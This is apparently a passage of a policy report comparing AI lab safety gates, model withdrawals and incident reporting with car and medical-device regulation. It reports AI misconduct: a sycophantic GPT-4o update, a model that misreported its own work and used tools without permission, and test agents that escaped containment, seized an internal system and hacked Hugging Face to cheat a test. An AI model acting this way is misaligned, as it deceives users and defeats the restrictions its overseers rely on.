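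OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level. It slowed the release, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a pause in the model's development. The company voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

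On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model two days later. By then it had isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it and required it to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of how well a model does what people want, before staff could use it.

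The gate therefore led OpenAI to delay a valuable product and strengthen its protections. But OpenAI released it less than four weeks after the reported slowdown. The company also defined the missing safeguards, built them and judged them adequate itself, whereas a medical device maker cannot change the FDA's criteria while its application is pending.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar structure. It defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and for other dangers, including models that might undermine human control. Early warning tests are meant to alert the lab before a model reaches one of these levels. Once a model reaches one, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the lab releases the model. Google DeepMind uses the safety engineers' term "safety case"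 for this argument, but again no outside authority has to accept it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic once had the strictest release rule. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes this commitment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from the thresholds for stronger safeguards, or if those safeguards were already in place.

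On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced these rules. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful lab paused while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research.

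Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. Anthropic is no longer bound to pause in other cases, though it says it would strongly consider it. An April revision made clear that it remains free to do so, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its version history.

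In place of the old rule, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses its models and explains whether their benefits justify the remaining risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the decision. If their argument relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern Anthropic, must also approve the report.

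| Lab | What triggers the gate | What the lab must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability in three areas | Sufficiently minimise severe risk before release; at Critical, during development too | Leadership, on the advice of an internal group |
| Anthropic | Thresholds for weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research | Explain the risks and why the benefits justify them; delay only in the two situations above | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust |
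| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | Make an adequate safety case before release | Internal governance body |

This is closer to how a medical device maker weighs benefit against risk than to how a web company uses an error budget. But device makers cannot usually justify a dangerous product on the grounds that a competitor sells a worse one. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer.

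A stricter rule would still have depended on uncertain measurements. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In 2024, it had admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

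### Iterative deployment

Safety frameworks cover only the most extreme dangers. For the rest, OpenAI relies heavily on iterative deployment, its name for releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. In *Our approach to AI safety*, published in April 2023, the company wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It said it could not predict every way people would use or abuse its models, so it would release them cautiously to a steadily growing group of users.

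OpenAI's second reason, which web companies rarely need, was to give society time to adjust to increasingly capable AI. It thought people would adjust better to a series of small steps than to one large one. *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, links this to a change in OpenAI's expectations. The company had once imagined artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, arriving at a single moment. That view favoured extreme caution, and OpenAI had initially withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019. By 2025 it expected continuous progress, and thought the best way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

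This is the same procedure as Graham's method of web release, with a broader justification. The argument is stronger for a chatbot than it was for Viaweb in one respect, because nobody can list in advance what hundreds of millions of people will ask. It still depends on two of Graham's conditions, that the company notices the harm and that the harm stays small until the company repairs it. OpenAI acknowledges the exception in its framework, noting that new kinds of severe risk may call for strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

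### The update that flattered its users

One example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025) and, three days later, in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. This one combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

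People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people in poor mental health or those who relied on the chatbot emotionally.

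The update had gone through the normal checks. Offline tests, which engineers run before real users see a model, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who received the new version seemed to like it. The company measured this by users' ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and use of the product. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users.

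Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The testers' unease conflicted with favourable numbers, and the company launched the update because users had responded well. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

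The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the update for three or four days.

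The response was remarkably fast compared with that of AECL, which took more than a year and a half to accept that its Therac-25 needed hardware protection. The failure was typical of web testing. The answers were too likeable, and the A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this because it measured whether people liked them. More users or a longer test would not have helped much unless somebody had also measured whether the advice was good for users. A rollback also could not undo decisions that users had already made with the model's encouragement.

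Hazard analysis might have done better, because an engineer using the guide word "more" would ask what happens if the model agrees with people more than intended, and how that might affect someone in a mental health crisis. The analysis would have required no new technology. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but nobody had made their concern a condition of release.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would start treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results were good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery, and let some users volunteer to try models early and give feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so it promised to communicate more about small updates and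 their known limitations.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Seventeen months later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of alignment test. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

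On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would concentrate on making future models safer.

GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have looked like an improvement if OpenAI had judged it mainly by whether it completed more tasks. This time the company had tests for the behaviour that worried it, and it let bad results outweigh better performance, as it had promised after the GPT-4o episode. The results also mattered under its framework, which allows OpenAI to argue that a highly capable model is safe partly because it follows instructions and shows little sign of deception. That argument would be weaker for a model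 that had become less reliable at following instructions and more deceptive.

This outcome was the closest that OpenAI had come to premarket review, but the company still set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Reports of the decision mention no published pass mark that an outsider could have checked. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the decision. OpenAI might have made the same decision in a quieter month, but one cancellation in these circumstances is weak evidence of a settled habit.

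At least one person on the safety team thought the older habit still dominated. David Robinson, who had led the team's transparency work, resigned within days of the cancellation and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but said the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

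Robinson's account is one former employee's view, and the cancelled launch shows that safety researchers could sometimes win an argument about a release. How often they win may depend on whom they report to. In July 2026, *OpenAI's Head Of Safety Is Reportedly Leaving As Part Of Company Reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the safety role. Such an executive can order researchers to fix a problem, which a separate safety chief might struggle to do, but also has to answer for any delay the fix causes.

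## What happens when a product already in use turns out to be dangerous?

Nobody depended on GPT-6.1 Astra when OpenAI cancelled it. If a product turns out to be dangerous once customers are using it, its maker has to reach every copy, and in some industries must also tell the government what went wrong. A web company usually rolls the product back to an earlier version and has no general duty to report doing so. A maker of cars or medical devices may have to recall the product, which legally means correcting or removing it after it has been sold and notifying a regulator and the owners. Owners don't always have to return anything, so the same kind of software patch can be a routine update at one company and a recall at another.

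### Cars: a duty to report the defect

American law requires carmakers to deal with defects that create an unreasonable risk to safety, such as failing brakes but not normally a failing radio. A car can also be defective when every part works as designed, if the design leads drivers to misuse it in ways the maker could have foreseen.

A manufacturer must report a defect within five working days after it or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decides that the defect affects safety (*49 C.F.R. Part 573*, reprinted by Chan Robles). The truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days instead (Carter, 1971, *FMVSR Interpretation*), but the limit stayed at five. The five days start at the decision rather than the first crash, so an honest but slow investigation can take years without missing the deadline. However, NHTSA can penalise a company that should have recognised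 the defect sooner.

The manufacturer must then notify owners, normally within 60 days, and either repair or replace the car at no charge or refund the owner. NHTSA's *Part 573* (2020) also bans the sale of new vehicles with the defect and requires quarterly progress reports on the recall, which the agency publishes.

Outsiders can start the process too. In September 2026, someone sent NHTSA three video links, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones. Nobody had reported a crash. The agency opened a public file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), and must now grant or deny the request for an investigation.

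### Tesla's recall by software update

Tesla's Autopilot steers automatically and adjusts the car's speed to traffic, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and those crashes killed 14 people. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible for 109 crashes, and in 59 of those an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react.

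NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers, whereas carmakers in the early 1960s would have blamed only the drivers. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" because drivers could use Autopilot very widely, but Autopilot checked their attention only weakly. Autopilot's steering also switched off when the driver adjusted the wheel, which gave drivers more reason to leave the steering alone than they had with rival systems, which paused and then resumed by themselves.

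After about two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 that covered 2,031,220 cars. It delivered the repair over the internet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- Some models showed larger warnings, higher on the screen.
- The software checked attention more strictly near traffic lights and stop signs on ordinary roads.
- It also monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on.
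- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost access to Autopilot for a week.
- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting, turning the wheel switched off the cruise control as well as the steering, so the car slowed noticeably and the driver was less likely to think it was still steering.

Tesla started sending the update in December and began formally notifying owners on 10 February, exactly 60 days after filing. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that the update had repaired 89.7% of the cars by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025. Recalls that require a visit to a garage rarely reach such a high share of cars.

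### Did the repairs work?

The completion rate counted cars that had received the software update, but by April 2024 NHTSA doubted that the update was enough. It opened an inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. The crashes fell into the same three groups NHTSA had identified before the recall: nine collisions with something in the car's path, six losses of control on slippery roads, and five crashes in which drivers had apparently switched off the automatic steering without realising.

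The agency's engineers covered the driver-facing camera and compared cars with and without the update. They found no difference in when the warnings began. The one-pull setting was off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. A car could therefore count as repaired even if its owner had never turned on part of the repair.

Tesla had also released updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, and NHTSA asked why the company had not treated these as recalls. The updates may well have made the cars safer, and a web company would see no problem in fixing a fault as soon as it could. But if a carmaker patches a safety defect without declaring it, owners don't learn that their cars were dangerous and regulators cannot easily check the repair.

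Twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove that the recall failed, since the update could have prevented many others. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, which would let it compare their crash rates. That comparison would still be imperfect, because Tesla mostly receives automatic data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

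Shladover wrote in Scientific American that the remedy was too weak from the start. Ford and General Motors used infrared cameras to check where drivers were looking, and Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to the motorways it was designed for. According to Shladover, Tesla refused to make such changes and only added warnings. Medical device makers who follow ISO 14971 must consider a safer design before relying on warnings.

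Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a similar problem, but its cars had no drivers who could be blamed. In December 2025, it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they might pass school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. It said it had already finished installing the fix by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was finished. In Austin, Texas, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

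Some remote repairs satisfy the regulator. Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA closed an investigation into failing power steering after Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars and fixed them with software. That repair was probably easier to check, because engineers can measure whether the steering motor is helping. To test the Autopilot repair, they have to find out whether drivers pay more attention, and to test Waymo's, they have to anticipate many different encounters with school buses.

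### Medical devices: approval for the repair

A device recall can also take place without the device leaving the hospital. If a manufacturer corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, it must report this to the FDA within ten working days of starting. The agency then assigns the recall to one of three classes:

- Class I means a reasonable probability that the device will cause death or serious harm.
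- Class II means that it may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that serious harm is unlikely.
- Class III means that it is unlikely to cause any harm.

The FDA makes Class I the most serious class of recall, the reverse of its classes for devices, in which Class III is the riskiest. A machine like the Therac-25, which sometimes gave fatal doses of radiation, would belong in recall Class I.

Medical device makers must also generally make a new submission to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even one intended as an improvement. This protects patients from repairs that introduce new faults, but it can leave a dangerous machine in use for longer, as happened with the Therac-25.

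The rule is especially awkward for AI devices, whose makers often want to retrain them on new data. The FDA therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan to get certain updates approved in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and assess their effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the device.

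Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version without another submission, provided that version detects a specified share of strokes in a specified set of test images. To have the software look for tumours as well, the company would probably have to apply again. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

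This gives device makers some of the freedom that web developers have, within limits that an outsider has accepted. But a plan depends on the quality of its tests, and one without a test for flattery could have allowed OpenAI's April 2025 update.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

AI labs can repair a model that runs on their own servers faster than almost any carmaker can repair a car, as OpenAI did after the flattering update. Some laws now require labs to report serious incidents, but labs usually replace a model without involving a regulator, and there is no official register of model defects comparable to NHTSA's files.

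When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers complained, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In January 2026, it gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire the model on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models had gained the warmth and creative abilities people liked in GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but did not mention a defect.

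According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima, OpenAI officials also said in internal meetings that they were dropping the model partly because they had found it hard to contain its potential for harm. By then, OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's excessive affirmation had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records the cases. But the entry is an AI-written summary of press coverage, and nobody at the OECD examined the conversations the way NHTSA's investigators examined crash data.

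If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI withdrew a product partly because it was dangerous but mainly told the public that it was out of date. A recall notice would have had to state the danger. OpenAI also left the retired models available through its developer interface, so other companies could still build products on them. It may have had good reasons, since a program that sorts invoices, for example, is unlikely to encourage delusions, but a regulator would probably have asked how OpenAI knew what those products did.

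Many users were instead upset about losing GPT-4o. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and one woman told the BBC she had cried over the "death" of her AI husband (Small, 2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign that followed the first withdrawal. In 402 of them (27%), people expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. Others had built their work around it, and one called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". In a larger collection, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that 5,566 posts, nearly a tenth of those it could classify, were about users' rights and the limits of a company's power to change a model.

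The users' complaint about notice is reasonable. A carmaker can't remotely take away a car just because most customers have moved to a newer one, but a ChatGPT subscriber has no lasting claim to a particular model. Still, people who post under a campaign slogan don't represent all users, and some of their attachment to the model may have been part of the harm alleged in the lawsuits.

Labs have responded with promises about deprecation, their word for phasing out a model. OpenAI said it would "always be clear about what's changing and when". It also offers business and education customers older models for a limited transition period, according to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Anthropic has promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and in November 2025 it committed to preserving such models for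 at least as long as the company exists.

These promises mainly protect customers from losing a model too soon. They don't commit the lab to telling customers if a model is dangerous, and a long notice period would be a bad idea for a dangerous model. Car owners need less notice because a recall usually repairs the car they already have. A lab often has to offer a different model, which may not suit the work or conversations people used the old one for.

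### Copies that nobody can call back

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it had kept the model's weights private. Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. If one of these models turns out to be dangerous, the developer can delete its own download page and publish a safer version, but existing copies keep working. Users can pass them on and can often remove the safeguards with further training.

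Car recalls depend on records that published weights don't have. Each car has an identification number and usually a registered owner, so the manufacturer knows whom to contact and can count the cars that remain unrepaired. People who download weights often don't register, and they can run their copies without connecting to the developer. Stolen weights would be hard to recall for the same reasons, which is one reason OpenAI encrypted its saved copies of Astra.

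Publishing weights also has benefits. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, users could have kept the model on their own computers, and outside researchers could have compared the versions from before and after the April update. But a developer cannot correct every copy of a published model, so the argument for releasing a product and fixing it later is much weaker for published weights than for a hosted model.

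### Europe's power to order a withdrawal

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which are not sold for one particular use. Under Article 93 of the Act, it may request that a provider meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Commission's AI Office can build up to such a request. It can demand documents from the lab and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It may then discuss remedies with the lab before making the request. If the lab offers commitments that deal with a large-scale risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The process somewhat resembles the meetings that led to Tesla's recall. The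 power to request is stronger than it sounds because the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Europe now has an outside authority that can demand a model's withdrawal, but Article 93 of the EU AI Act lacks most of the routine procedures of a car recall. It doesn't require a lab to declare a defect within days, notify each user or publish a completion rate. The AI Office also has few staff for the job. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

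It is unclear what a recall would mean for a model whose weights have been published. The EU AI Act defines recalling an AI system as returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A lab could take a model it hosts out of service within hours. If it had published the weights, it could stop offering the model in Europe, but it could not disable copies people had already downloaded.

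### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Speed | Completeness | Proof of repair | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car recall | Weeks by software, often years through garages | Published every quarter | Regulator can test repaired cars and reopen the case | Defect report and investigation files |
| Device recall | Varies; a significant change may need review first | Maker checks that customers have acted | Maker validates the change; FDA may review it | FDA publishes the reason and class |
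| Web rollback | Minutes to hours | Nearly all users | Company's own measurements | Usually none |
| Replacement of a hosted AI model | Hours to days | All users of the service, though other services may keep the old model | Mainly the lab's own tests | What the lab chooses to publish |
| New version of published weights | As soon as it is ready | Old copies remain | Anyone can compare the versions | Both versions, but often no account of the defect |

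Labs could roll back models just as quickly and still leave a better public record. Tesla didn't have to wait for letters to reach owners before sending its update, and Waymo finished installing its fix before it announced the recall. A lab could likewise replace a dangerous model at once and report the defect a few days later.

Deciding which faults to report would be harder, since a chatbot produces countless bad answers and a duty to declare them all would be useless. Car regulators decide partly by how serious the consequences are. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into a feature that lets owners move their Teslas by phone. It had received reports of about 100 crashes, but Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that they mostly caused minor damage at low speed and injured nobody. Tesla had also released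 six updates to the feature, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026). A similar threshold for AI models could leave out clumsy prose and most factual mistakes but include a pattern of encouraging suicidal users.

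## Who has to be told when something goes wrong?

A threshold for serious faults does little good if nobody outside the company hears about those faults. Makers of cars and medical devices must report signs of trouble to a regulator, often before they know whether their product was to blame. Web companies mostly decide for themselves what to tell outsiders, and AI labs started with the same freedom. The laws that now limit it are so new that most of the evidence about how they work comes from one incident, a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

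### Web software: postmortems, status pages and security flaws

After a serious outage, engineers at a web company usually write a blameless postmortem, an account of the failure meant to find causes in the system, not to punish individuals. Google's engineers write one if, for instance, an outage lasts longer than an agreed limit, the service loses data, or a person finds a problem that the monitoring missed. They describe what happened, how it affected users, what caused it and what should be fixed.

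If an engineer deleted a database by typing the wrong command, the postmortem should explain why the command looked right and why the system accepted it. An engineer who expects to lose their job over a mistake has good reason to hide it, so companies give up some individual accountability in return for better information. They took this approach from aviation and medicine.

But the readers are mostly colleagues. A company publishes a version for outsiders if it wants to, as Google did after its June 2025 outage. Many also run a status page that shows customers which services are working, but they write the entries themselves and can be slow to admit a problem. The main legal exception is personal data. European companies generally have 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach, and every American state requires companies to notify people whose data has leaked.

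A stricter custom, called coordinated disclosure, applies to security flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in another company's software tells the company privately and gives it time, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before publishing the details. If the company ignores the report, the flaw may become public while the company's customers are still exposed. That threat gives outsiders some leverage, which the hospital physicists who reported faults in the Therac-25 did not have.

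### Cars: reporting the warning signs

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 after Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, came apart and killed more than 200 people. Ford had already replaced tyres in other countries while American regulators knew little about the problem. The Act requires carmakers to tell NHTSA about foreign recalls of similar vehicles within five working days.

The act also created early-warning reports. Every quarter, larger carmakers send NHTSA details of each claim that a defect in their vehicles killed or injured someone, and the number of complaints, warranty repairs and similar reports for each part of the car. They must include claims they dispute, so that NHTSA's analysts can spot a pattern before the company admits to a defect. The public can read the data on deaths, injuries and property damage, but NHTSA keeps the warranty and complaint figures confidential.

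The system relies on companies to report accurately. In 2015, NHTSA fined Honda $70 million, partly for failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over 11 years. Honda blamed some of the omissions on data-entry and programming errors.

Quarterly totals are too slow and too coarse for automated driving, so in 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report individual crashes in which an automated system was in use during the 30 seconds before the crash. The order originally gave them one day to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag, and an amendment in June 2025 extended this to five days. Operators of driverless cars also report many less serious crashes monthly. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold some details as confidential, as Tesla has done with its crash descriptions. A prompt report can also mislead, as when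 Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, failed to mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### Medical devices: a public file of suspicions

A device maker has 30 days to tell the FDA once it learns that its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same limit applies to a malfunction that hurt nobody but would probably hurt someone if it happened again. If the problem needs urgent action to protect the public, the limit is five working days. The company cannot wait until it has reproduced the fault, as AECL tried to do. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. They normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer.

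The FDA removes patients' names and publishes the reports in a searchable public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). FDA staff look for patterns in the reports that might justify an investigation or a recall. When AECL told the hospital in Yakima that there had apparently been no similar cases, the hospital's staff had no such database to check.

The FDA's MAUDE database cannot show how often a medical device fails. Many of the reports are unverified, several may describe the same event, and the database doesn't record how many patients used the device safely. Many failures never reach it. Congress's auditors found in 1986 that the FDA heard about less than 1% of device problems in hospitals, which helped persuade Congress to make hospitals report them. The FDA later let some manufacturers send summaries that stayed out of MAUDE. It ended that programme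 in 2019, after Kaiser Health News revealed that the summaries covered more than a million incidents since 2016.

### AI: short deadlines and high thresholds

Until recently, AI labs reported incidents only if they chose to. The AI Incident Database, a public, searchable collection, relies mainly on press coverage and published statements, so it contains few incidents that companies have kept quiet. Three sets of rules now require reporting, although one is not yet in force.

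| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a lab must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January | Deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model of its own developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours |
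| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the AI Act, which is now enforceable | Serious incidents | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

These deadlines are often shorter than those for medical devices, but labs have to report far fewer events. A device maker must report a malfunction that could hurt someone if it happened again. Under SB 53, a lab must report a loss of control only if it has killed or injured someone or meets one of the law's other conditions.

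The public cannot read the reports either. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which can share them with lawmakers and other agencies. CalMatters (2025) reported that people cannot obtain them through public records requests and that even lawmakers may receive redacted versions. The office must publish anonymised summaries starting in 2027. The European Commission receives reports under the EU code and does not have to publish them.

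Neither California nor the Commission appears to have published a report from an AI lab. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear" whether labs were obeying SB 53, according to Mission Local.

SB 53 does give the state some information before an accident. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the largest labs must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. But a lab's assessment of possible failures is much less useful than a carmaker's count of problems customers have reported.

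### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It had tried to keep the agents (models working on tasks by themselves) away from the internet and from each other. The agents found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face in an attempt to cheat on the test.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before this. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a makeshift message board, and also found unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of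 an internal system. They shut it down and rebuilt it, and tests resumed two days later. The leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the messages.

OpenAI did tell one outside company, JFrog, which made the compromised system. On 6 July, it reported the software flaw that the agents had exploited. The web's custom of coordinated disclosure worked within a day because everyone involved recognised a security flaw and knew whom to tell. No such custom existed for reporting that agents had escaped their restrictions, although that news was more important to anyone they might attack next.

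The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected them itself, shut them out and told law enforcement. On 16 July it warned its users in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which said the company did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI to investigate its test systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

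OpenAI went public within about a day of making the connection, faster than any of the AI rules would have required, but it took much longer to understand what its own alarms meant. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can't shorten that delay. Early-warning reports for cars partly avoid the problem because companies must pass on claims they haven't investigated. A similar duty for labs might have covered the alarms in June and early July, though a quarterly report would have come too late for Hugging Face.

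### What OpenAI published

OpenAI added to its account over the following weeks. OpenAI (2026) first wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cited Reuters' sources, who said OpenAI had not known what happened until after Hugging Face contained the attack. The later timeline partly supports both versions. OpenAI's own alarm led it to the connection with the attack, but that alarm concerned later activity and came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

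Executives elsewhere in the industry demanded details, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack. At a security conference in early August, it described the 4 July incident, Fortune (2026) reported. The technical report, published later that month, covered events going back to the spring.

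Some of this delay was reasonable, since investigators had to reconstruct what a very large number of agents had done. But OpenAI's responders had handled the alarms of 27 June and 5 July at the time, so the company could have mentioned them in its first announcement.

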